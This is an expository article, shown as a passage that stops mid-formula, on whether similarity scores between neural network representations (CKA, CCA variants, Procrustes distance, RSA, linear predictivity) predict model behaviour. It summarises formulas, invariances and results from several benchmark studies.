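# When similarity between internal representations fails to predict behaviour in learning systems

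## Internal representations, similarity measures and the behaviour they stand for

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many simple units, called neurons, and each neuron produces one number per input, called its activation. Together, a layer's activations form the network's internal representation of that input. Researchers compare these representations across networks, across the layers of one network, and between networks and brains. They usually summarize each comparison as a single number, called a similarity score.

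A similarity score describes the systems' internal representations, but people often want to know about the systems' behaviour, such as which answers they give, how often those answers are right, how they cope with unfamiliar data and how they respond to more training. Whether the score is a good guide to that behaviour depends a good deal on the formula used to compute it.

### Activations as a matrix

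A comparison starts with a set of comparison inputs, say 1,000 images, which the researcher feeds to both networks. If the chosen layer has p neurons, its activations for n inputs fill a matrix with n rows and p columns. Row i holds everything the layer computes for input i, and column j holds the responses of neuron j to all the inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey that defines 53 measures, write a network as a chain of layer functions, so that the representation R at layer l is the result of applying the first l of them to every input:

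R = f⁽ˡ⁾( … f⁽²⁾( f⁽¹⁾(inputs) ) … )

Two such matrices, X and Y, have matching rows because both networks received the same inputs in the same order, but their columns do not match. Neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so neuron 5 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 5 in the other, and the two layers may have different widths. Subtracting one matrix from the other would therefore be meaningless. Each similarity measure is in effect a different way of comparing the matrices despite this mismatch.

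Most measures require researchers to first centre each column by subtracting its mean. In convolutional networks, a common type for images, a layer yields a grid of values for each of several channels. Researchers flatten these grids into a matrix, with either one long row per image or a separate row for each grid position. With one long row per image, a measure that does not depend on the order of the columns also does not depend on where in the image a response occurred.

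### What people infer from a score

The inference at issue is that two systems with similar representations will behave alike. Few papers state this outright, but it is implicit in why researchers compare representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe note in *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) that researchers compare the neural codes of artificial and biological networks to uncover what the networks do, while analytical understanding of how representation and function relate remains limited.

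Much of this work concerns training methods and architectures. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) examines whether networks that start from different random weights develop similar representations, and which layers of two architectures correspond. Other studies compare supervised with self-supervised training, or ordinary networks with networks made more resistant to adversarial inputs, which are altered to cause mistakes.

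Similarity also guides practical choices. Klabunde and colleagues describe a score designed to pick the compressed word embeddings (vectors that represent words) that would perform best on later tasks. They also cite methods that train a small "student" network to match the representations of a large "teacher". Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, include the transfer of knowledge between models among the basic questions that comparisons address. A similar question arises when choosing a pretrained model to adapt to a new task. Neuroscientists have used similarity measures to compare brain areas, individuals and species, and later to compare brains with artificial networks. People often take a high score between a network and a brain region as a sign that the two work in the same way.

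These uses depend on the inference to different degrees. A claim that two training methods lead to similar representations can be just about representations, but someone who picks a model by its similarity score cares about the representation only as a predictor of performance. Proxy divergence occurs when the measure does not track the behaviour that people chose it to predict.

### The measures and their formulas

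X has n rows and p₁ columns, and Y has n rows and p₂ columns, where p₁ is the smaller width. Each column of both matrices has mean zero. Xᵀ is the transpose of X, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gets round the mismatch of neurons by comparing inputs with inputs. The n-by-n matrix XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of rows of X, in other words how alike the first network's representations of each two inputs are, and YYᵀ holds the same for the second. The linear version of CKA is

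CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

The numerator equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. CKA is thus the cosine of the angle between the two tables of pairwise similarities. The 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* ranks it among the most widely used measures for comparing architectures and training settings.

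Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) works on the neurons instead. It looks for one weighted combination of the neurons in X and one of the neurons in Y whose values across the inputs correlate as strongly as possible, then for a second pair uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on until it has p₁ correlations:

ρᵢ = max corr(Xwᵢ, Yvᵢ), and mean CCA = (1/p₁) Σᵢ ρᵢ

Mean CCA is the average strength of these best matches. All the matches count equally, including those between directions in which the activations hardly vary and may be mostly noise. Two variants try to repair this. SVCCA first discards the weakest principal components (the directions of least variation), usually keeping enough to explain 99 per cent of the variance, and then computes mean CCA on the rest. Projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, keeps every correlation but weights it:

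PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨Xwᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here xⱼ is column j of X, so the formula gives more weight to matched directions that account for more of the activity in X. Because the weights come from X alone, swapping X and Y can change the score.

CKA and CCA are closer relatives than their descriptions suggest. Let uᵢ and vⱼ now stand for the principal components of the two representations, written as unit vectors over the inputs, and λᵢ and μⱼ for the amounts of variance they carry. Kornblith and colleagues show that

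mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p₁

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / ( √Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ² )

Both measures add up the overlaps between components. CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances of the two components, so a few high-variance components can almost entirely determine the score.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance lays one representation over the other as well as possible and measures what is left:

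d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations Q = √( ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 nuc(XᵀY) )

"Rotations" here include reflections, and nuc stands for the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The Procrustes distance is 0 for a perfect match. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) uses the squared distance and first scales both matrices to Frobenius norm 1, so the result lies between 0 and 2.

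Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, also compares inputs with inputs. For each system it fills a table S with the distances between the representations of all pairs of inputs, lists the n(n−1)/2 entries below the diagonal as a vector v(S), and correlates the two lists:

RSA(X, Y) = corr( v(S), v(S′) )

In representational similarity analysis, researchers choose a distance measure to fill each table of pairwise distances and a correlation to compare the tables. The original version used Pearson correlation across neurons for the distances and Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, to compare the tables.

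Linear predictivity, finally, is the share of the variance in one representation that a linear regression from the other can explain:

R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖² over all matrices B

It too has a direction. A rich representation may predict a poor one almost perfectly while the reverse regression fails.

Different similarity measures often give conflicting results for the same pair of systems. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) makes this point about both artificial networks and brain regions.

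### Which changes leave a score as it was

Much of the conflict comes from invariances, which are changes to a representation that leave a given measure's score unchanged. The table covers three: rotating the whole cloud of activation vectors, multiplying every activation by the same positive number, and applying any invertible linear map, which may also stretch some directions and squeeze others. The entries follow Kornblith and colleagues and Klabunde and colleagues, and those for RSA also draw on *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022).

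| Measure | Ignores rotation? | Ignores uniform rescaling? | Ignores any invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if the retained components span the same space |
| PWCCA | No | Yes | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Only if both matrices are first scaled to norm 1 | No |
| RSA | With Euclidean distance, yes; with Pearson correlation across neurons, no | Yes, with a rank correlation between the tables | No |
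| Linear predictivity | Yes | Yes | Only in the representation that does the predicting |

The differences in the last column can lead to very different scores for the same pair of layers, as a made-up example shows. One layer has two neurons whose activations are uncorrelated across the inputs, and the first neuron's activations have ten times the standard deviation of the second's. A layer in another network carries the same two signals with the standard deviations swapped. An invertible linear map turns one layer's activations into the other's, so mean CCA, PWCCA and linear predictivity all equal 1, their maximum. But linear CKA is 0.02, and the squared Procrustes distance, after scaling, is 1.6 out of a possible 2.

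The argument for trusting the high scores is that the rest of the network can undo the difference. If a layer's activations X feed into a next layer with weights W, that layer receives XW. If X is replaced with XA, for any invertible matrix A, and W with A⁻¹W, the product is the same, so the network's output does not change. On this view, a similarity measure should be unaffected by A.

Kornblith and colleagues give several reasons to reject invariance to invertible linear maps. Once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are comparison inputs, a measure with this invariance gives every full-rank representation the same score. They also point out that A affects training. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, makes its fastest progress along directions of large variance, so stretching a direction can change what a network learns next even where it doesn't change the network's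 current outputs. The argument from compensation also assumes that the later weights do compensate. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) observes that batch normalisation, a routine operation that rescales each neuron's activations, is an invertible linear map that changes a network's behaviour.

Whether a score of 1 is fair depends on the behaviour in question. If each of the two-neuron networks has a readout (the later part that turns a representation into an output) fitted to its own activations, both can give identical answers, and the score is fair. But using the first network's readout on the second without refitting it will generally change the answers. Even a rotation can cause problems, as in an example Klabunde and colleagues mention, where word embeddings are built so that an axis runs between opposites such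 as "bright" and "dark", and rotating them destroys the meaning of the axes.

### Measuring behaviour

Outputs are easier to compare than activations because they don't need to be aligned first. For a classifier with C classes, the outputs for n inputs form an n × C matrix O of probabilities, and column 3 represents the same class in both networks.

The crudest functional measure is the difference in accuracy, |acc(O) − acc(O′)|. It says nothing about which inputs each network gets wrong. The disagreement rate does better on that score, since it is the share of inputs on which the two top-ranked classes differ:

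disagreement = (1/n) Σᵢ [ top class of Oᵢ ≠ top class of O′ᵢ ]

where the bracket counts 1 if true and 0 if false. Two networks that each err on 10 per cent of the inputs have an accuracy difference of zero, yet their disagreement can lie anywhere between 0 and 20 per cent. Low error rates limit how much two networks can disagree, so a disagreement of 5 per cent may be small on a hard task with many classes and large on an easy one.

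Disagreement in turn leaves out confidence. One network may choose a class with 51 per cent probability and the other with 99. Divergences between output probabilities pick this up, and a common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each network's probabilities lie from the average M of the two:

JSD = (1/2n) Σᵢ [ KL(Oᵢ ‖ Mᵢ) + KL(O′ᵢ ‖ Mᵢ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another.

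Ding and colleagues use two further kinds of behaviour. The first is linear-probe accuracy, the accuracy of a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the frozen representation, for instance to tell positive from negative film reviews. Because the probe is a new readout, its accuracy shows what someone could extract from the representation, whether or not the network itself uses it. The second is out-of-distribution accuracy, the accuracy of the whole network on data from a different source than its training data. This tests the network without a new readout, but on inputs that may be quite unlike those used to compute the similarity score.

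Model stitching goes further than a probe by applying one network's readout to another's representation. The researcher joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other through a small trained layer and measures how much accuracy remains. Almudévar and Ortega divide the stitched network's accuracy by that of the network that supplied the later layers. They do this in both directions and use the lower result as the score, because stitching can succeed in one direction but fail in the other when one representation has information that the other lacks.

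### Two kinds of error

Ding and colleagues treat a similarity measure as a test that sorts pairs of representations into "essentially the same" and "importantly different", and they describe its errors with two terms from statistics. A measure has poor sensitivity if it misses a change that alters behaviour, such as the removal of a component that a probe relied on. It has poor specificity if it reports a difference where behaviour is unchanged, as when two models trained identically except for their random starting weights give the same answers.

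Building an invariance into a similarity measure means assuming in advance that a certain change in the representation does not matter. If that change does affect the behaviour of interest, the measure will always miss it. If it does not, a measure without the invariance will report differences that are irrelevant to that behaviour. The same change can affect one behaviour but not another, so a measure can be sensitive enough to predict probe accuracy and still fail to predict out-of-distribution accuracy.

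Almudévar and Ortega call two representations similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input, and functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the correct answer. They prove that similar representations are functionally similar for every task whose correct answer is a fixed function of the input, because such an answer contains no information beyond what is in the input. Functionally similar representations need not be similar, because two networks can keep the same relevant information and discard different irrelevant details.

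The proof applies only when two representations carry exactly the same information, whereas practical similarity scores are values such as 0.9 or 0.7. It does not address the geometry that CKA and Procrustes distance measure. It also assumes ideal readouts that extract all the available information. Almudévar and Ortega extend the result to readouts of limited power, provided that maps of the same limited kind convert each representation into the other without loss. The readouts in two real networks may not be ideal and may differ from each other.

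Klabunde and colleagues are more pessimistic about measures in actual use, concluding that "one generally cannot expect functional and representational measures to correlate". Two networks may give the same outputs from dissimilar representations, or agree merely because the test inputs were easy. A high representational score may reflect an invariance that does not suit the representations being compared. They allow one exception. If two networks behave very differently, and their final classification layers cannot account for it, then their representations must differ at some layer, and some measure ought to show it. A researcher may not have picked that layer or measure, however. Researchers can still use this exception to check the measures, because outputs are easy to interpret and they can produce known differences in behaviour and see which scores change.

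## How well similarity scores track behaviour in benchmark tests

Ding and colleagues first checked specificity by comparing representations alone. Networks that differ only in their random seeds (the numbers that fix their starting weights) usually behave alike on familiar data, so a good measure should find their corresponding layers similar. Ding and colleagues used five pairs of copies of BERT base, a language network with 12 layers of 768 neurons. The copies in each pair differed only in their seed for pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. For each pair, they computed the distance from every layer of the first copy to every layer of both copies, then averaged the results over the five pairs.

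PWCCA, the weighted variant of CCA, failed this check. Its distance between layer 7 of one copy and layer 7 of the other was greater than its distance between layer 7 and any other layer of the same network. CKA did better, since it distinguished the other copy's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same network. Procrustes distance did so only for layers four or five steps apart. Ding and colleagues suggest that random starting weights add noise mostly to the minor components of a representation. These components change little between layers of a single network, and CCA-type measures may give them too much weight.

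The check relies on the intuition that changing the seed hardly matters. That intuition is only partly right, so Ding and colleagues used measured behaviour instead.

### The rank-correlation procedure

Their procedure takes a distance d and one behaviour f, such as the accuracy of a linear probe, and has four steps:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some known respect, for example in seed or layer depth, and measure f for each.
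2. Choose the representation with the highest f as the reference, A.
3. For every other representation B, compute the behaviour gap |f(A) − f(B)| and the distance d(A, B).
4. Report the rank correlation between the gaps and the distances.

A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists. Kendall's τ looks at every two representations B and C and asks whether the one further from A also has the larger behaviour gap:

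τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks, and for these data it is usually somewhat larger than τ. Both are 1 when the two orders match, −1 when they are reversed, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

The best model serves as the reference because networks can perform badly in many different ways. A weak model may be far from the good models and even further from other weak models that make different mistakes. If a weak model were the reference, even a measure that works well could give large distances between models with similar accuracy.

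### Results by task

The table gives Spearman's ρ. Where Ding and colleagues ran a task on several layers separately, the figure is the average over those layers. The PWCCA column is empty for images because the image models' layers had more dimensions than there were comparison inputs.

| Representations compared | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 BERT base models, 12 layers each | Probe accuracy, QNLI | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
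| The same | Probe accuracy, SST-2 | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| 10 BERT base models, with minor components deleted | Probe accuracy, SST-2 | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| 100 BERT base models, different fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| 100 BERT medium models, different pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on the Antonymy stress test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| The same | Accuracy on the Numerical stress test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
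| 5 ResNet-14 models, 14 layers each | Probe accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| The same | Probe accuracy, SVHN | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| 100 ResNet-14 models, different seeds | Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

The language probes give the highest correlations, between about 0.75 and 0.9. The QNLI task is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and the SST-2 task is to judge whether a film review is positive. On QNLI, Procrustes distance has a τ of 0.67, which means it puts about five pairs in six in the right order. PWCCA ranks last on both layer-depth tasks. This is consistent with its failure on the seed check, because probe accuracy depends strongly on depth and only weakly on seed. But when the set includes representations with deleted components, PWCCA ranks first and CKA last. Procrustes is at or near the top in both cases.

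Layer depth is a fairly easy test, however. Any measure that grows with the separation between two layers would do well on it, perhaps even a count of the layers in between. Scores of 0.9 therefore show that CKA and Procrustes detect large differences in depth, but they are weaker evidence of how well these measures compare two networks at the same depth.

The HANS task makes that second comparison. Another research group had fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT base model (trained it further for a particular task) 100 times with different seeds. The task, from the MNLI dataset, was to judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether the second follows from the first. HANS contains sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shortcuts. In the subset used in the benchmark, the second sentence reuses the words of the first but does not follow from it, as with "the judge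 thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". The 100 models perform about equally well on ordinary MNLI data, but their accuracy on this subset ranges from 0 to nearly 60 per cent.

All three measures captured part of this variation, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.57. Procrustes had a τ of 0.40, which means it ordered about seven pairs in ten correctly. Ding and colleagues computed the representations on ordinary MNLI sentences, so the distances partly predicted the models' behaviour on quite different inputs. The result also changes the interpretation of the seed check, because some of the sensitivity to seeds that had counted against PWCCA and Procrustes reflected real differences in behaviour.

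The choice of layer made a large difference. CKA scored 0.66 at layer 7 but only 0.19 at layer 12, the last layer, where PWCCA scored 0.57. Ding and colleagues resampled the 100 models 2,000 times to test whether the differences between measures could be due to chance. In layers 8 to 12, PWCCA scored significantly higher than Procrustes, which scored significantly higher than CKA. In earlier layers, the differences were not always significant.

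The measures largely failed on the remaining tasks. The Antonymy and Numerical stress tests alter the MNLI task so that the answer depends on opposites or quantities. They were run on 100 copies of BERT medium, a smaller network, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. Procrustes had a τ of 0.05 on the Numerical test, meaning it ordered 52 per cent of pairs correctly, barely better than chance. The image task used 100 small convolutional networks and 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Procrustes averaged 0.06 on this task, with 0.17 for one type of noise and −0.23 for changes of contrast. Ding and colleagues published these tasks as a challenge set for future measures.

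They offer several explanations. Accuracy varied less across models on the challenge tasks than on HANS, so there was less variation to detect. It may also be harder to account for pretraining and fine-tuning seeds when both vary at once. They note that CKA depends on the few directions of largest variance, which can hide meaningful differences in other directions. They also suspect that the Numerical test has a low signal-to-noise ratio.

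None of these explanations has been tested directly, and the HANS and stress-test sets differ in both their spread of accuracy and their mix of seeds. The image networks had only one kind of seed, and their correlations were still close to zero, so mixing two kinds cannot be the whole explanation.

### What such a correlation can and cannot show

Ding and colleagues expect correlations well below 1 even from a good measure, because a similarity measure has to respond to every important way in which representations vary, whereas f is a single behaviour. For example, two networks may differ in how they handle negation, rare words and long sentences. These differences can all increase the measured distance between the networks but will have little effect on the results of a test about numbers. Ding and colleagues therefore look for a measure that correlates consistently across many behaviours.

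A simple model shows how much the choice of networks matters. Suppose the distance is the sum of the behaviour gap, with standard deviation s, and unrelated differences, with standard deviation u. If the two are independent, the ordinary correlation between distance and gap is

s / √(s² + u²)

If the behaviour gaps vary twice as much as the unrelated differences, the correlation is 0.89. If they vary a quarter as much, it is 0.24, even though the measure is equally good and only the set of networks has changed. The same measure can therefore give a correlation of 0.9 across layers and 0.2 across seeds. A researcher choosing among similar, well-trained networks is in the second situation, so the 0.9 is of little help.

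A rank correlation also cannot supply a threshold, because it uses only order. It can support the claim that networks further from the reference tend to differ more from it in accuracy, but not the claim that two networks with a CKA of 0.95 will agree on 98 per cent of inputs. When the only reference is the best network, the correlation also doesn't show how well the measure compares two other networks.

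A large number of comparisons can also be misleading. The benchmark of Ding and colleagues has 30,480 examples, but they come from just over 300 networks, many of which share a pretraining seed. The usual significance tests assume independent examples, so they overstate the significance of the correlations. Ding and colleagues note this and add that a proper correction would only strengthen their finding that the correlations on the Numerical test are mostly not significant.

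### ReSi: 24 measures and six tests

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) widened the comparison to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets. The benchmark covers language models, vision models and graph networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. It uses only the final hidden layer, except in a test of layer order.

ReSi's six tests use two ways of deciding which representations should count as similar. One, *grounding by prediction*, assumes that if two models predict differently, their representations should differ too. One test correlates similarity scores with differences in accuracy, and another correlates them with differences in individual outputs, measured by the disagreement rate and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For each dataset and architecture, ReSi compares all 45 pairs of ten models that differ only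 in random seed, instead of comparing every model with the best one. The assumption can fail because a difference in predictions may arise in the final classification layer and not in the representation beneath it.

*Grounding by design* uses the way the models were made. The researchers train groups of models differently and then check whether a measure rates pairs from the same group as more similar than pairs from different groups. There are four such tests:

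- In label randomization, some groups learn the true labels and others have to memorize labels that are partly or wholly random.
- In shortcut affinity, the training data contain an artificial clue to the label, and its reliability varies from group to group.
- In augmentation, the groups see different amounts of altered training data, which should make them more or less robust to such alterations.
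- In layer monotonicity, neighbouring layers of a single network should be more similar than layers further apart.

For the first three of these, the main score is the area under a precision–recall curve, which reaches 1 when every pair of models from the same group ranks as more similar than every pair from different groups. A high score shows that the measure detects a difference in training, but this is only indirect evidence about behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues checked each group's validation performance to confirm that the training had the intended effect, but they acknowledge that two models with identical behaviour could still work differently inside.

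No measure ranked first in every domain. Averaged over all tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for vision. This rarely used measure finds each input's nearest neighbours in the two representations and computes how much the two sets overlap. Measures based on neighbours also did well on graphs. Procrustes distance ranked in the top half in every domain, consistent with the earlier results of Ding and colleagues. RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

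The table shows the benchmark's worked examples, with one network per domain. It gives the Spearman correlation of similarity scores with differences in accuracy and with differences in outputs (Jensen–Shannon divergence). A positive value means that more similar representations went with smaller differences in behaviour. Distance correlation is a measure related to CKA that uses tables of pairwise distances.

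| Measure | GraphSAGE (graph): accuracy | GraphSAGE: outputs | BERT (language): accuracy | BERT: outputs | ResNet18 (vision): accuracy | ResNet18: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.27 | 0.58 | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Distance correlation | 0.42 | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Procrustes | 0.28 | 0.63 | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| RSA | 0.32 | 0.63 | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
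| Jaccard | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.54 | −0.11 | 0.36 |
| PWCCA | −0.05 | 0.38 | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| Linear regression | 0.17 | 0.48 | −0.38 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

For GraphSAGE and BERT, most of these measures track outputs better than accuracy. This makes sense because models that differ only in seed often have very similar accuracies, and part of the gap between them may be due to chance on a particular test set. The negative values for BERT are harder to explain. For six of the 24 measures, including PWCCA and linear regression, the correlation with accuracy differences was significantly below zero, so pairs that looked more alike tended to have larger accuracy gaps. But each model appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so one or two unusual models could produce this pattern.

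Results on the tests by design are just as uneven. On the shortcut test, CKA separates the groups perfectly for GraphSAGE and ResNet18 but scores 0.38 for BERT, where no measure scores above 0.64. PWCCA orders the layers of GraphSAGE and BERT perfectly but scores 0.11 on those of ResNet18.

Data preparation can also change how well a similarity score tracks behaviour. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance, which differ only in whether each matrix is first scaled to the same overall size. For GraphSAGE's outputs, the correlation is 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without it. On BERT's randomized labels, the scaled version scores 0.49 and the unscaled version scores 0.86. The overall size of the activations therefore seems to be informative in some cases and misleading in others.

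Klabunde and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a measure to suit their task. For those who care most about differences in outputs, they recommend Jaccard similarity for vision, distance correlation for language and RSA for graphs. These recommendations apply to the final layers of models that differ in seed, the only case in which ReSi tests measures against outputs.

### Vision models with larger differences

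Similarity scores correlate more strongly with behaviour when the models are less alike. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared eight common measures on 19 vision models. These included convolutional networks and transformers, with supervised and self-supervised training, and untrained versions of four architectures.

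To measure behaviour, Bo and colleagues trained a linear readout on each model's activations and recorded its answers on held-out images. They used 20 datasets, ranging from sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs of familiar objects to new tasks such as telling flowers or faces apart. They compared the models' answers in several ways, for example by class probabilities, by which classes the models confused and by which images they got right. For each dataset, they then correlated the resulting table of behavioural similarity between models with the corresponding table for each representational measure.

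| Measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The top three measures all compare the overall geometry of the representations. Linear predictivity, which is widely used in neuroscience, does much worse, probably because regression is too flexible. Bo and colleagues found that regression can predict an untrained network's activations from those of a trained one, so linear predictivity gives a high score to two networks with very different abilities.

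The behavioural measures agreed well with one another, with an average correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the representational measures. Confusion about what counts as similar behaviour therefore does not fully explain the disagreement among similarity measures.

Bo and colleagues also tested how well each measure separates trained from untrained models, using the statistic d′. This is the mean similarity between trained models minus the mean similarity between trained and untrained models, divided by a pooled standard deviation. Procrustes averaged 3.73, while CCA and linear predictivity averaged 0.57 and 0.55. Every behavioural measure separated the two groups well, with a d′ of at least 1.68, but none separated convolutional networks from transformers by more than 0.61. Soft-matching distance, which pairs up individual neurons, showed the opposite pattern. It separated the two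 architectures better than any other measure (1.61), although the choice of architecture had little effect on behaviour.

These results help to explain the high correlations. An untrained network differs from a trained one in both representation and behaviour, so a measure that detects this one difference will get many entries of the table right. The three measures that best matched behaviour were also the best at separating trained from untrained models. Bo and colleagues accept that their contrasts are coarse and that they did not explore finer ones, such as changes of starting weights. The 0.70 for Procrustes is therefore good evidence that it can distinguish competent networks from incompetent ones. The ReSi figures are more relevant to networks that differ only in seed, and they are much lower for vision.

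The behaviour also comes from new linear readouts fitted to the activations being compared, and a different kind of readout could change the ranking of similarity measures. For example, a readout that relies on a few neurons might favour measures that match individual neurons.

### Combining several layers

Almost all these measures compare only two layers at a time. A measure that uses several layers at once might capture more of what determines a network's behaviour. Khandait and Gerken (2026) built one in *From Layers to Networks* using diffusion geometry, which describes the shape of a dataset through random walks between its points.

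Their method starts from CKA's table of similarities between N inputs, centred so that each row sums to zero. They shrink the entries by a factor α and add 1/N to each:

P = 1/N + α · (centred similarities)

If α is small enough, no entry is negative and every row sums to 1. The table then describes a random walk, in which entry (i, j) is the probability of stepping from input i to input j, and steps to similar inputs are more likely. So far nothing has changed, because CKA computed from P equals ordinary CKA. But tables of this kind can be multiplied. The product of the tables for layers 1 to n,

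P(n) · … · P(2) · P(1),

describes a walk that uses the similarities of a different layer at each step. It strengthens links between inputs that several layers treat as similar and weakens those that depend on one layer alone. CKA between the products of two networks gives a score called AD-CKA, and the same construction with distance correlation gives AD-DistCorr (AD stands for alternating diffusion).

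On some ReSi tests the gains are large. For BERT on SST-2, the correlation with accuracy differences rises from −0.06 with ordinary CKA to 0.43 with AD-CKA. The best of the 24 existing measures reaches 0.35. For SmolLM2, a larger language model, AD-DistCorr correlates at 0.74 with output differences, against 0.57 for the best existing measure. The gains in vision are smaller. On ResNet18 and ResNet101, a simpler variant that multiplies a single layer's table by itself beats ordinary CKA by 0.02.

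However, the gains in language do not carry over from SST-2 to MNLI. Khandait and Gerken report that on MNLI, AD-CKA's correlation with accuracy differences is −0.09 for BERT, −0.25 for ALBERT (a variant of BERT) and 0.02 for SmolLM2, all lower than the correlations for ordinary CKA. For SmolLM2's outputs, AD-CKA's correlation falls from 0.74 on SST-2 to −0.34 on MNLI. Even on SST-2, AD-CKA scores 0.14 for ALBERT, compared with 0.66 for ordinary CKA. Khandait and Gerken acknowledge that results on graphs are mixed.

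The choice of layers may explain some of this. Khandait and Gerken used different layers for each test and architecture, such as layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 of BERT for accuracy but only 11 and 12 for outputs, and they describe these layers as the ones that performed best. If they compared options on the benchmark itself, the scores will be somewhat too favourable. They could not simply include every layer of a deep network, because long products drift towards a uniform table that contains no information.

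The challenge set of Ding and colleagues avoids this problem because BERT medium has only eight layers and AD-CKA used them all. AD-CKA reached a rank correlation of 0.41 on the Antonymy test, where the best earlier measure had 0.24, and 0.20 on the Numerical test, where the best had 0.12. But those earlier figures are averages over eight separate layers, and some layers did much better than others. On the Antonymy test, AD-CKA still beats Procrustes, CKA and PWCCA at their best layers, where the highest score is 0.35. On the Numerical test, ordinary CKA scored 0.26 at layer 6, higher than AD-CKA, although a researcher would have had to know in advance to choose that layer.

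## Same behaviour from different representations, and different behaviour from the same ones

The low correlations in the seed tests could mean that the measures are poor, but even a perfect measure might do badly there, because a network's output also depends on its readout. The readout can cancel a difference between two hidden layers, and different readouts can produce different outputs from identical hidden layers.

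### Two small networks

Network A has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Its first-layer weights are diag(1, 1), so each hidden neuron receives one input unchanged, and its readout (1, 1) adds the two activations. Network B has the same layout, but its first-layer weights are diag(10, 0.1), which multiply the first input by 10 and the second by 0.1. Its readout (0.1, 10) reverses this scaling.

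| Input | A's hidden layer | B's hidden layer | Output of A and of B | Output of A's hidden layer with readout (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−10, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | 1 | −1 |
| (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −0.1) | −1 | 1 |

A and B give the same output for these four inputs and for every other input, because 10 × 0.1 = 1 for both neurons. Their hidden layers still differ. With X for A's activations and Y for B's,

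XᵀX = diag(2, 2), YᵀY = diag(200, 0.02), YᵀX = diag(20, 0.2)

CKA = (20² + 0.2²) / ( √(2² + 2²) · √(200² + 0.02²) ) ≈ 0.71

The squared Procrustes distance, after scaling, is 0.57 out of a possible 2. Mean CCA, which invertible linear maps do not change, is 1. The CKA value is close to 1/√2, the lower limit under rescaling when A has two equally active neurons. With k equally active neurons the limit is 1/√k, so two networks with 100 neurons could have identical outputs and a CKA of about 0.1.

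The network in the last column of the table differs from A only in its readout, which is (1, −1). Its hidden activations are the same as A's, so CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, yet its outputs have the opposite sign from A's on half the inputs. A readout of (−1, −1) would reverse the sign on all four. No measure that compares only the hidden layers could detect these differences.

### Every optimal two-layer linear network

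Braun and colleagues worked out how far this freedom extends in two-layer linear networks, which compute hidden activations h = W₁x and outputs W₂h. A pair of weight matrices minimises the mean squared error on the training data exactly when

W₂W₁Σxx = Σyx

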